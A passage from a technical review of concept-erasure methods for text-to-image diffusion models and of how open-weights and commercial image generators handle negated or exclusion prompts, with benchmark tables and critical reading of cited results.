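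$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,\varnothing)\big],$$

which is the classifier-free guidance formula with a scale of $-\eta$. ESD trains the network to make this prediction whenever it receives the concept's name:

1. Make two copies of the model and freeze one of them.
2. Give the other copy the concept's name and let it denoise a random latent part of the way.
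3. Have the frozen copy predict the noise in that latent twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
4. Combine the two predictions into the target.
5. Adjust the trainable copy so that its own prediction for the name moves closer to the target.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran 1,000 such updates for each concept. The method requires no training pictures, because the frozen copy already contains all the information needed about the concept.

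In the earlier invented example, a number measured how strongly a prediction points towards an object X. It was 0.1 for an empty prompt and 1.0 for X. With $\eta=1$, the target for X is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. At a guidance scale of 7.5, a prompt naming X used to give 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.9 = 6.85. After perfect training, if the prediction for the empty prompt hasn't changed, it gives 0.1 + 7.5 × (−0.8 − 0.1) = −6.65, so guidance now pushes the picture away from X.

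Erasure can work even if the network doesn't process the word "without" correctly. If ESD erased glasses completely, "a man without glasses" and "a man with glasses" would both produce a man with bare eyes. That makes erasure a poor tool for leaving glasses out of one picture.

The result also depends on which weights the method trains, and two versions differ in this. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. With van Gogh as the target, it removed his style mainly when the prompt named him. ESD-u changes the other layers, and it also removed traces of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

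In a test of style removal, 13 people saw five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a sixth picture was by the same artist. The test covered five modern artists or series, including Tyler Edlin, whose CLIP score had barely changed under SuppressEOT.

| Sixth picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Stable Diffusion, asked for the artist's style | 3.21 |
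| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion with a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Stable Diffusion with Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 |

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) subtracts an extra term for the unwanted concept during denoising. ESD-x did best by a wide margin, but the comparison put negative prompts at a disadvantage. The artist's name was in both the main and negative prompts, so the two predictions partly cancelled.

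Stronger erasure removed more nudity but also made the model worse at drawing ordinary objects. With an erasure strength of $\eta=1$, nudity disappeared in 83% of cases and the model's accuracy on ordinary objects fell by 7%. With $\eta=10$, nudity disappeared in 92% of cases and accuracy fell by 34%.

### Rewriting what a name means to the image network

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips the repeated training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the matrices that turn text vectors into the keys and values of cross-attention. If $W_{\text{old}}$ is one of these matrices and $c$ is the vector for an artist's name, the image network receives $W_{\text{old}}c$. UCE looks for a new matrix $W$ that gives the name a harmless meaning:

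1. Choose a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name, and compute its output $v^*=W_{\text{old}}c_{\text{art}}$.
2. List the concepts to preserve, such as other artists.
3. Find the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{erased}}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{\text{preserved}}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum makes the erased names behave like their replacements, and the second keeps the outputs for the preserved names as they were. An exact formula gives the best $W$, so the edit takes less than a minute. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a third term in the objective that also helps preserve other concepts and ensures the formula has a solution.

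The simplest case shows where side effects come from. Suppose that there is one name to erase, no list of concepts to preserve, and a penalty $\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ on changing the matrix. The best matrix then gives any other text vector $x$ the output

$$Wx=W_{\text{old}}x+\frac{c\cdot x}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\,\big(v^*-W_{\text{old}}c\big).$$

Erasing a name also shifts the output for every text vector that overlaps with it, in proportion to the overlap. If $\lambda$ is very small and the vectors for "Monet" and "van Gogh" have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, Monet's output shifts 30% as much as van Gogh's. Explicitly preserving Monet counteracts this, but nobody can list every concept.

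Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues could erase up to 100 artists from a model before its general quality dropped clearly. They measured quality with FID, which compares generated pictures with real photographs (lower is better). It was 14.5 for the original model, 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500. They used 1,000 artists and preserved the ones they didn't erase. Each vector has only 768 numbers, so a matrix can't set 1,000 outputs independently, and the solution has to be a compromise.

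They also compared UCE with ESD-u on ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls. They used a classifier to measure how often the pictures showed the requested object.

| Model | Accuracy for the erased object | Accuracy for the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |

Churches were the hardest objects for ESD-u to erase, at 54.2%. It sometimes removed the crosses and left the building. UCE appears to be better both at erasing objects and at preserving the rest of the model. In another group's object test, reported in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), UCE again erased the most and ESD the least, but UCE preserved the other objects worst. The evidence that UCE erases objects better is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves the rest of the model intact.

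Later methods such as MACE build on both ideas. MACE trains a small add-on for each concept, then merges the add-ons with an exact formula, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts together. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE depends on the denoising schedule, so it can't work on autoregressive generators, which don't use diffusion.

ESD may have trouble with newer diffusion models that generate images in only a few steps, such as FLUX.1-schnell. These models learn to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single prediction. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) proposes that this distorts the difference between predictions with and without the concept, which ESD needs to compute its target.

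### Why one keyword isn't enough

Both methods need a text that stands for the concept, usually its name. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a name misses other ways of describing the concept and also overlaps with other concepts. Barack Obama is also "the first Black U.S. president", so a model may still generate him from that description after his name is erased. The vector for "man" overlaps with the one for "woman", so erasing "man" can damage "woman". The UCE formula above shows how this damage arises.

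Diversified Unlearning adds to existing erasure methods. For methods like ESD, it replaces the concept's name with about 20 prompts that put the concept in everyday situations. The image model learns, for example, to treat "Barack Obama waving" like "a man waving", two prompts that differ only in the person. A language model writes the situations, and the researchers keep only prompts that reliably produce the concept.

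Methods like UCE edit the output for the whole encoded prompt, so if a prompt mentions both Obama and waving, they would erase waving along with Obama. Pham and colleagues instead mix a tiny amount of other vectors into the vectors for the name, which keep 99.9% of their original value.

They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion. A vision-language model scored how closely the pictures resembled the people or characters named in the prompts, on a scale converted to percentages. A good method scores low on the erased concept and high on the others.

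| Erased concept | Method | Erased: name only | Erased: diversified | Others: name only | Others: diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten celebrities | ESD | 11.8% | 5.5% | 31.7% | 46.2% |
| Ten celebrities | UCE | 4.5% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 24.4% |
| Mario | ESD | 16.3% | 13.5% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| Mario | UCE | 21.8% | 26.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

ESD improved throughout. UCE became better at erasing the target celebrities but worse at preserving other celebrities and at erasing Mario, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. Describing situations in more detail didn't always help either. When Pham and colleagues erased the actor Henry Cavill with ESD, moderately detailed prompts worked best. The most detailed prompts added scenery and a second person, which probably distracted from his identity.

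Pham and colleagues also note that people can often still recover concepts that a method has supposedly erased.

### Damage to other abilities

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, examined whether erasing one concept makes a model worse at following unrelated prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They used each of 17 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested whether the model still drew objects in the right colours, shapes, positions and numbers. The table gives results for eight of the methods.

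| Method | Nudity removed | Change in average score on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32.0% | −3.5% |

EraseDiff's perfect score for removing nudity means little because the resulting model can hardly draw anything. When asked for a single ordinary object, it drew the object correctly only 6% of the time, down from 93%.

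Some erasure methods are better than others at both removing a concept and preserving the model's other abilities. In results from Komaei Koma and colleagues, ACE and ResAlign-u removed nearly all nudity and barely lowered the average, while MACE removed less than UCE and did far more damage. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that there is a consistent trade-off between strong erasure and the model's other abilities.

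Some losses don't show in the averages. UCE's average rose slightly because its scores for shapes and textures improved, but it got worse at drawing two objects together. In a second test, the original model drew both objects 35% of the time and the UCE version 27%. The ACE version managed 34%, but its score for positions in the first test fell by almost a third. The original model was already poor at placing objects, so even a small change in that score is a large percentage change.

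Forget-Me-Not, which had a low removal score, trains the network to reduce its attention to the words for the target concept. Li and colleagues had found that glasses stayed in the picture when they set the attention on "glasses" to zero. Forget-Me-Not may have failed for a similar reason, although nudity is also hard to remove with a method that works through specific words.

### Van Gogh and Picasso

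An artist who wants protection from imitation might prefer erasure, but a user who wants one picture free of van Gogh's style could edit the text embedding instead. *Negation without Confusion* uses van Gogh and Picasso to compare DeRO, which edits the embedding with the help of a language model's prompts, to five methods that change the weights: ESD, UCE, MACE, RECE and SPEED. RECE and SPEED calculate their edits directly, as UCE does.

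The main scores are CLIP similarities between each picture and two versions of the prompt. One version includes the artist's name, so a low score suggests that the style is gone. The other leaves the name out, so a high score suggests that the picture still shows everything else the user wanted. These are the results for van Gogh on three of the four base models:

| Base model | Method | Similarity to prompt with name | Similarity to prompt without name |
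|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | none | 0.743 | 0.843 |
| | SPEED | 0.584 | 0.684 |
| | MACE | 0.654 | 0.754 |
| | DeRO | 0.339 | 0.854 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | none | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| | RECE | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| | DeRO | 0.344 | 0.864 |
| FLUX.1 | none | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| | ESD | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| | UCE | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| | DeRO | 0.581 | 0.781 |

Many of the numbers in this table can't be right. Two different texts should almost never have the same similarity to a set of pictures to three decimals, yet the two columns are identical for RECE, ESD, UCE and two of the unmodified models. In the first three rows, they differ by exactly 0.100. The most likely explanation is an error in preparing the table. Taken at face value, the results show that DeRO was best at both removing the style and keeping the rest of the picture on all three models.

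On SDXL, the fourth base model, DeRO raised both similarities from 0.607 to 0.721. The paper presents this rise as an improvement. That is correct for the prompt without the name, but for the prompt with the name, the rise would mean that the picture became more like van Gogh's work.

The Picasso results contain fewer repeated values, and DeRO again had the lowest similarity to the prompt with the name on every base model. However, some of the printed changes don't match the scores. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, for example, the similarity to the prompt without the name rises from 0.772 to 0.834, a change of 0.062, but the table lists 0.156.

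Ratings by 32 volunteers don't depend on these columns. The volunteers rated how well pictures matched the prompt after a style was removed, and DeRO scored 0.609, ESD 0.265 and the unmodified model 0.125. This is reasonable evidence that DeRO beats ESD on the pictures the volunteers saw. The study didn't include MACE, RECE, SPEED or UCE, so it provides no evidence about them.

The comparison also leaves out the main drawback of changing weights, which is damage to other artists' styles. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced RECE, measured this damage with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look. Erasing van Gogh with ESD-x changed pictures in his style by 0.40 and pictures in unrelated artists' styles by 0.26. DeRO avoids this damage because it edits only the current prompt.

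### Adding a negative prompt to an erased model

Because erasure is often incomplete, a developer might add a negative prompt as a second safeguard. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025; NeurIPS workshop) tested this on versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 modified with DUO, an erasure method that trains on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. The study combined these models with SLD and with SAFREE, which moves the prompt's text vectors away from those of the unwanted concept.

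The table shows the share of pictures that a detector judged safe, using 95 deliberately difficult prompts for nudity and 150 prompts for violence.

| Strength of erasure | Nudity: erasure only | With SLD | With SAFREE | Violence: erasure only | With SLD | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 90% | 95% | 94% | 61% | 56% | 54% |
| Strong | 93% | 94% | 84% | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Weak | 72% | 72% | 68% | 61% | 76% | 79% |
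| Weakest | 44% | 48% | 57% | 19% | 58% | 57% |

With the two stronger settings, the additions helped by at most five percentage points and sometimes made the model less safe. Differences of a few points could be chance with so few prompts, but SAFREE's drop from 93% to 84% is harder to explain that way. The paper's title is still too sweeping, because both methods roughly tripled the share of pictures without violence where erasure was weakest.

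Shin and colleagues explain the failures by what erasure does to the negative prompt. SLD subtracts a multiple of

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing),$$

where $n$ is a text that names the unwanted concept. In the original model, this difference points towards the concept. An erased model no longer responds to the name, so its prediction for $n$ is close to the one for an empty prompt, and there is almost nothing left to subtract. This also fits the large gains for violence under weak erasure, where the model presumably still responded to the negative prompt.

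ESD could make the problem worse. It trains the network to move away from a concept when given its name, so the difference would point away from the concept. Subtracting that difference would push the picture back towards the concept. Shin and colleagues tested only DUO, so this remains a prediction.

The explanation is less convincing for SAFREE, which compares text vectors before they reach the image network. If erasure doesn't change the text encoder, SAFREE receives the same vectors for the unwanted concept as before. Its failures may instead come from the erased network responding differently to the edited prompt, a possibility the experiment didn't examine.

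## Commercial and instruction-trained systems that exclude concepts more often

Unlike an image network alone, a commercial image service may use a language model to rewrite the prompt before the network receives it, and may decline a request. The best evidence that a written instruction can keep something out of a picture comes from one of these services, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.

### One added sentence

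Adding "No tiger should appear in the image" to prompts such as "as fierce as a tiger" made open-weights models draw the animal more often. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Image-1.5 by adding the same kind of sentence to 75 prompts about something a person remembers or imagines and 118 prompts containing a comparison. They generated one picture for each prompt. The table shows how often the named thing appeared.

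| Model | Memory or imagination: original | With added sentence | Comparison: original | With added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 89% | 14% | 57% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 76% | 77% | 47% | 59% |
| OmniGen2 | 89% | 83% | 51% | 61% |
| Qwen-Image | 90% | 91% | 69% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 88% | 87% | 40% | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 87% | 87% | 68% | 74% |

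GPT-Image drew these concepts in 57% of 42 pictures when nothing ruled them out, so its success at excluding them doesn't come from being bad at drawing them. The 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is far too small to explain a fall to 8%.

GPT-Image declined eight of the prompts with the added sentence, and Huang and colleagues left these out. Counting them as failures would raise the two rates to about 20% and 10%. In most of the 14% that failed, the picture showed the thing as a thought or memory, such as in a thought bubble, which the original prompt allows but the added sentence doesn't.

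This experiment resembles an unlearning instruction because the prompt mentions something and a separate sentence forbids it. It is an easier test than "forget van Gogh", since the prompt never asks for a picture of the forbidden thing, and it didn't cover artistic styles or the word "forget". But it shows that a user can sometimes suppress an object with one plain sentence.

### Negations from templates and from users

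Huang and colleagues also tested ordinary negated prompts on three proprietary systems: GPT-Image, Ideogram v3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana). The table shows how often the excluded concept appeared.

| System | Template negations | Same prompts, name blanked out | Negations written by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 2% | 55% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 3% | 38% |
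| Five open-weights models | 34–64% | 0–2% | 67–72% |

When told to exclude an object, GPT-Image drew it no more often than when the prompt didn't name it, so it showed no sign of the pink elephant effect on these prompts.

All three proprietary systems did much worse on the users' prompts, most of which asked to leave out part of the subject, such as a nose. There were only 62 of these prompts, and each system made one picture per prompt, so the margins of error are about 11 to 12 percentage points. The automatic labels also somewhat overstate failures. Even so, GPT-Image probably failed on a substantial share of the prompts.

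The proprietary systems also have a smaller advantage when the prompt mentions something without clearly excluding it. Across all of OverReal, they wrongly drew the mentioned thing in 41% to 49% of pictures, compared with 53% to 73% for the open-weights models.

### The same systems on another benchmark

Results on the T2I-NSI benchmark seem to contradict these. Gautam and colleagues tested GPT-Image-1.5, Nano Banana and Midjourney v7. GPT-Image scored 0.093 and Nano Banana 0.090 on the negation sensitivity index, where 1 is perfect. GPT-Image succeeded on only 1.6% of prompt pairs by the benchmark's strictest measure, whereas it had left out the object in 98% of the pictures from OverReal's templates.

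These systems beat the open-weights models on both benchmarks. Gautam and colleagues ran the proprietary systems' prompts on three open-weights models, so differences between prompts couldn't affect the comparison. GPT-Image scored 3.5 times the open-weights average of 0.027, and Nano Banana scored 3.3 times the average on its own prompts.

Midjourney scored 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from the open-weights models on identical prompts, so a proprietary system isn't necessarily good at exclusion. However, its test had only 228 pairs, all using separate negating words such as "no", the form open-weights models handle worst.

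Estimates of how often GPT-Image succeeds differ partly because the prompts differ. Gautam and colleagues divided their 1,200 pairs equally among three forms of negation and five types of target, or 80 pairs per combination. Only a fifth of the pairs target a single object, and only 80 of those negate it with a separate word, as in "no streetlights". The rest include properties, relations and nested negations. OverReal's template prompts, by contrast, all exclude whole objects.

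The scoring also makes success hard to achieve. CLIP's score is nearly always around 0.6, so a pair can count as a success only if the benchmark's two other scorers both give the positive prompt's picture at least 0.7 and the negated prompt's picture at most 0.3. If complete removals typically had an index of only 0.21, as in the earlier lamp example, a score of 0.093 would correspond to complete removal in about 44% of pairs rather than 9%.

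The class shares are easier to compare without the pairs where the software didn't clearly find the concept in the positive picture. That leaves 26% to 38% of each system's pairs. The table, calculated from the published shares, shows what happened to the concept in the negated pictures from those pairs.

| System | Score stayed high | Score fell to the middle range | Score fell to low |
|---|---|---|---|
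| Nano Banana | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 30% | 66% | 4% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 51% | 49% | 0.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Midjourney v7 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 65% | 35% | 0.1% |

The middle range can include complete removals, as in the lamp example. The software therefore classified the concept as clearly retained in only about three in ten of these pairs for GPT-Image and Nano Banana, compared with more than half for the other systems. The comparison is approximate because the open-weights figures come from a larger set of different prompts.

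Human raters could determine how many of the middling scores were successes, but Gautam and colleagues' raters judged images only from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. They found about twelve times as many successes in those images as the software did. The correction for GPT-Image could be larger or smaller. OverReal's automatic labels have better support because they matched human labels on its own negated prompts.

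### Newer systems and a broader test

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of generators on 600 prompts, each in a short and a long version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can read images, judged whether each picture met the prompt's requirements. One of the ten main scores, "grammar", combines negation with linking pronouns to the right object and keeping features consistent across objects.

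| System | Grammar, short English prompts | Grammar, long English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-1.5 | 92.3% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 94.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 89.6% | 93.2% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| Nano Banana | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| Best open-weights model | 77.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 61.0% | 73.9% |
| Seedream 3.0 | 60.3% | 75.1% |

("GPT-4o-1.5" appears to be the paper's name for GPT-Image-1.5.)

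These scores fit the other evidence that GPT-Image and Nano Banana do better than most open-weights models. They don't measure negation separately, so a system could gain several points by getting better at pronouns. Google makes both the judge and Nano Banana, but a bias towards Google's models wouldn't explain why OpenAI's systems came first.

Seedream 3.0 and 4.5 are both proprietary, yet they differ by almost 24 points on short prompts. A change between the two versions improved the model's handling of grammar, but that change can't be identified from the benchmark.

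### Rewriting the prompt

Commercial systems often use a language model to expand a short prompt into a detailed one. If the expanded prompt doesn't name the unwanted concept, the image network doesn't have to process a negation.

Huang and colleagues tested this by giving open-weights models prompts rewritten by either Ideogram's Magic Prompt or the Qwen-Image rewriter used in their attention measurements. The table shows how often the excluded object appeared in images generated from the template negations.

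| Model | Original prompt | Qwen rewriter | Magic Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| OmniGen2 | 51% | 20% | 9% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 81% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 27% | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64% | 34% | 11% |

Both rewriters recognised the exclusions, but Qwen's rewriter kept them as explicit statements in 98% of its prompts, while Magic Prompt deleted the object's name from 95% of its prompts. The object appeared in 35% of pictures when the prompt named it as something to exclude, and in 0% when the prompt didn't name it.

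That 0% leaves out eight prompts whose excluded object is a normal part of the scene, such as a keyboard beside a laptop. These probably account for most of the failures that remain with Magic Prompt. Deleting "keyboard" from the prompt doesn't help if the image network puts keyboards next to laptops anyway. The bakery without bread poses the same problem, which DeRO tries to solve by describing bare shelves.

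Magic Prompt may explain nearly all of Ideogram's success on the templates. Ideogram's own system drew the excluded object in 8% of pictures, while the open-weights models drew it in 7% to 11% after Magic Prompt rewrote their prompts. Ideogram's image network may therefore be no better at handling "no" than theirs. This would also fit Ideogram's 55% failure rate on users' negations, because a portrait prompt will normally produce a nose if "no nose" is deleted from it.

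Rewriting works less well when the prompt doesn't explicitly exclude the concept. Magic Prompt deleted the concept's name from 41% of prompts about memories and imagination and from 55% of prompts with comparisons. Qwen's rewriter deleted it from 0% and 15%, respectively. Sometimes a rewriter made the concept more likely to appear by describing it as visible. In those cases, it appeared in 84% of pictures across all kinds of prompt.

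Rewriting prompts doesn't guarantee success, as an older system, DALL-E 3, shows. In 2023, OpenAI described expanding users' prompts for it. The 2024 study by Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman included DALL-E 3, and Gautam and colleagues report that negated prompts failed most often and that no model exceeded 50% agreement with human raters.

### What the companies reveal

Ideogram returns the rewritten prompt with the picture, so Huang and colleagues could reuse it. OpenAI and Google don't provide the rewritten prompts for GPT-Image and Nano Banana. When GPT-Image leaves out a tiger, outsiders can't tell whether its image generator received the word "tiger".

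Simple deletion would explain GPT-Image's 2% failure rate on the templates and much of its success with the added sentence. It is a less convincing explanation for the users' prompts, where GPT-Image failed 28% of the time and Ideogram 55%. GPT-Image's rewriter may replace "no nose" with a positive description, such as "a smooth, blank face". Its image generator may also be better at following negations. Publishing the rewritten prompts would help separate these explanations, because researchers could give the same text to an open-weights model and compare the pictures.

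A prompt rewriter could make an unlearning instruction work even if the image network can't interpret "forget". If a prompt says "forget van Gogh" but also asks for his picture, a language model could describe an ordinary man and leave out the painter's name. Language models can follow such commands to some extent, as the Harry Potter experiment showed. However, the rewriter would have to resolve the conflict in the prompt, and it might reasonably treat the prompt as a request for van Gogh.

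### A different kind of image generator

GPT-Image's advantage might also come from its architecture. OpenAI has described the image generator it built into GPT-4o as autoregressive. Autoregressive generators represent a picture as a sequence of tokens and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words, though some hybrids add a diffusion stage.

Elfatairy and colleagues included two open-weights models of this type, Janus-Pro-7B and BLIP3-o NEXT, in NegT2IBench. These models had the two highest scores on prompts with one negated statement. Weak models can satisfy negated prompts by accident, so the table compares Janus-Pro-7B and BLIP3-o NEXT with diffusion models that are about equally good at positive statements.

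| Model | Type | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o NEXT | autoregressive or hybrid | 67.2% | 48.7% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | diffusion | 66.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-Image | diffusion | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | autoregressive or hybrid | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | diffusion | 57.9% | 47.5% |

BLIP3-o NEXT scores 13.5 points higher than Qwen-Image on negation, although the two are equally accurate on positive statements. Its lead over HunyuanImage is only 4 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage are both diffusion models, yet they differ by more than 4 points, so training or other design choices must matter too.

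Even the best of these models failed on nearly half of the negated prompts. An autoregressive design may help a little, but it evidently isn't enough. NegT2IBench tested no proprietary systems, so its scores can't be compared directly with GPT-Image's results elsewhere.

### Training that rewards exclusion

Developers can also train a generator to follow instructions after it has learned from captions. In one approach, reinforcement learning, the generator makes pictures, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated pictures more likely. Whether this improves exclusion depends on the scorer.

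Huang and colleagues compared right and wrong pictures from the same negated prompt using CLIPScore, VQAScore and three other scorers. The table shows how often each scorer rated the picture with the excluded object higher.

| Scorer | What it estimates | Preferred the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | match between picture and prompt | 75% |
| PickScore | human preference | 72% |
| HPSv2 | human preference | 65% |
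| VQAScore | match between picture and prompt | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | match between picture and prompt | 0% |

Training a generator to maximise PickScore could therefore teach it to draw the horse that a prompt excludes, while training with a language model as the judge would reward leaving it out. A company that switched from a scorer like PickScore to a language-model judge could make its generator much better at excluding concepts without changing the architecture. Huang and colleagues did not train any generators, so this remains a prediction. OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed enough about their training to show whether the choice of scorer explains their results.

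### Learning to remove things from pictures

Image editors, which change a picture according to an instruction such as "remove the lamp", offer another way to test whether training can teach exclusion. Developers can train an editor on examples that each contain the original picture, the instruction, and the edited picture.

These examples avoid the main problem with captions, which is that a named lamp is nearly always in the picture. In a removal example, the instruction names the lamp and the edited picture lacks it. Suppose a million edits mention a lamp and 300,000 of them remove it. A network that ignored "remove" would get those 300,000 wrong, compared with 1,000 in the earlier caption example, so training would push much harder to correct the mistake.

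But an editing model has an easier task. It starts with a picture that contains the lamp, and only has to replace the lamp with something that matches the surroundings. A generator that starts from noise has no lamp to locate or erase, so it must avoid drawing one. An editing model could therefore follow "remove the lamp" very well and still fail on "a desk without a lamp".

Results from models that can both generate and edit pictures suggest that the skill doesn't transfer automatically from editing to generation. OmniGen2 can edit pictures on instruction, yet it drew the excluded object in 51% of pictures from OverReal's templates. Adding a sentence that excluded something remembered or imagined reduced the rate slightly, from 89% to 83%, but the rate rose for comparisons. FLUX.2-klein-9B, which can also edit, had the lowest score for single negated statements in NegT2IBench.

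Black Forest Labs built its Kontext models for editing, and they did better on Wang and colleagues' grammar score than the company's earlier FLUX-Pro-1.1-Ultra. On short English prompts, the earlier model scored 68.2%, Kontext Pro 72.7% and Kontext Max 78.5%. Their overall scores rose by similar amounts, from 70.5% to 75.8% and 80.0%, so the improvement may reflect better models in general and have little to do with learning to remove things.

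A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same generator on image edits, leaving all removals out of one copy's training data. Researchers could then give both copies text prompts such as "a desk without a lamp", with no picture to edit. If the copy trained on removals drew fewer lamps for the first prompt, and both copies drew them equally often for "a desk with a lamp", then learning to remove objects would have improved how the generator handles "without".
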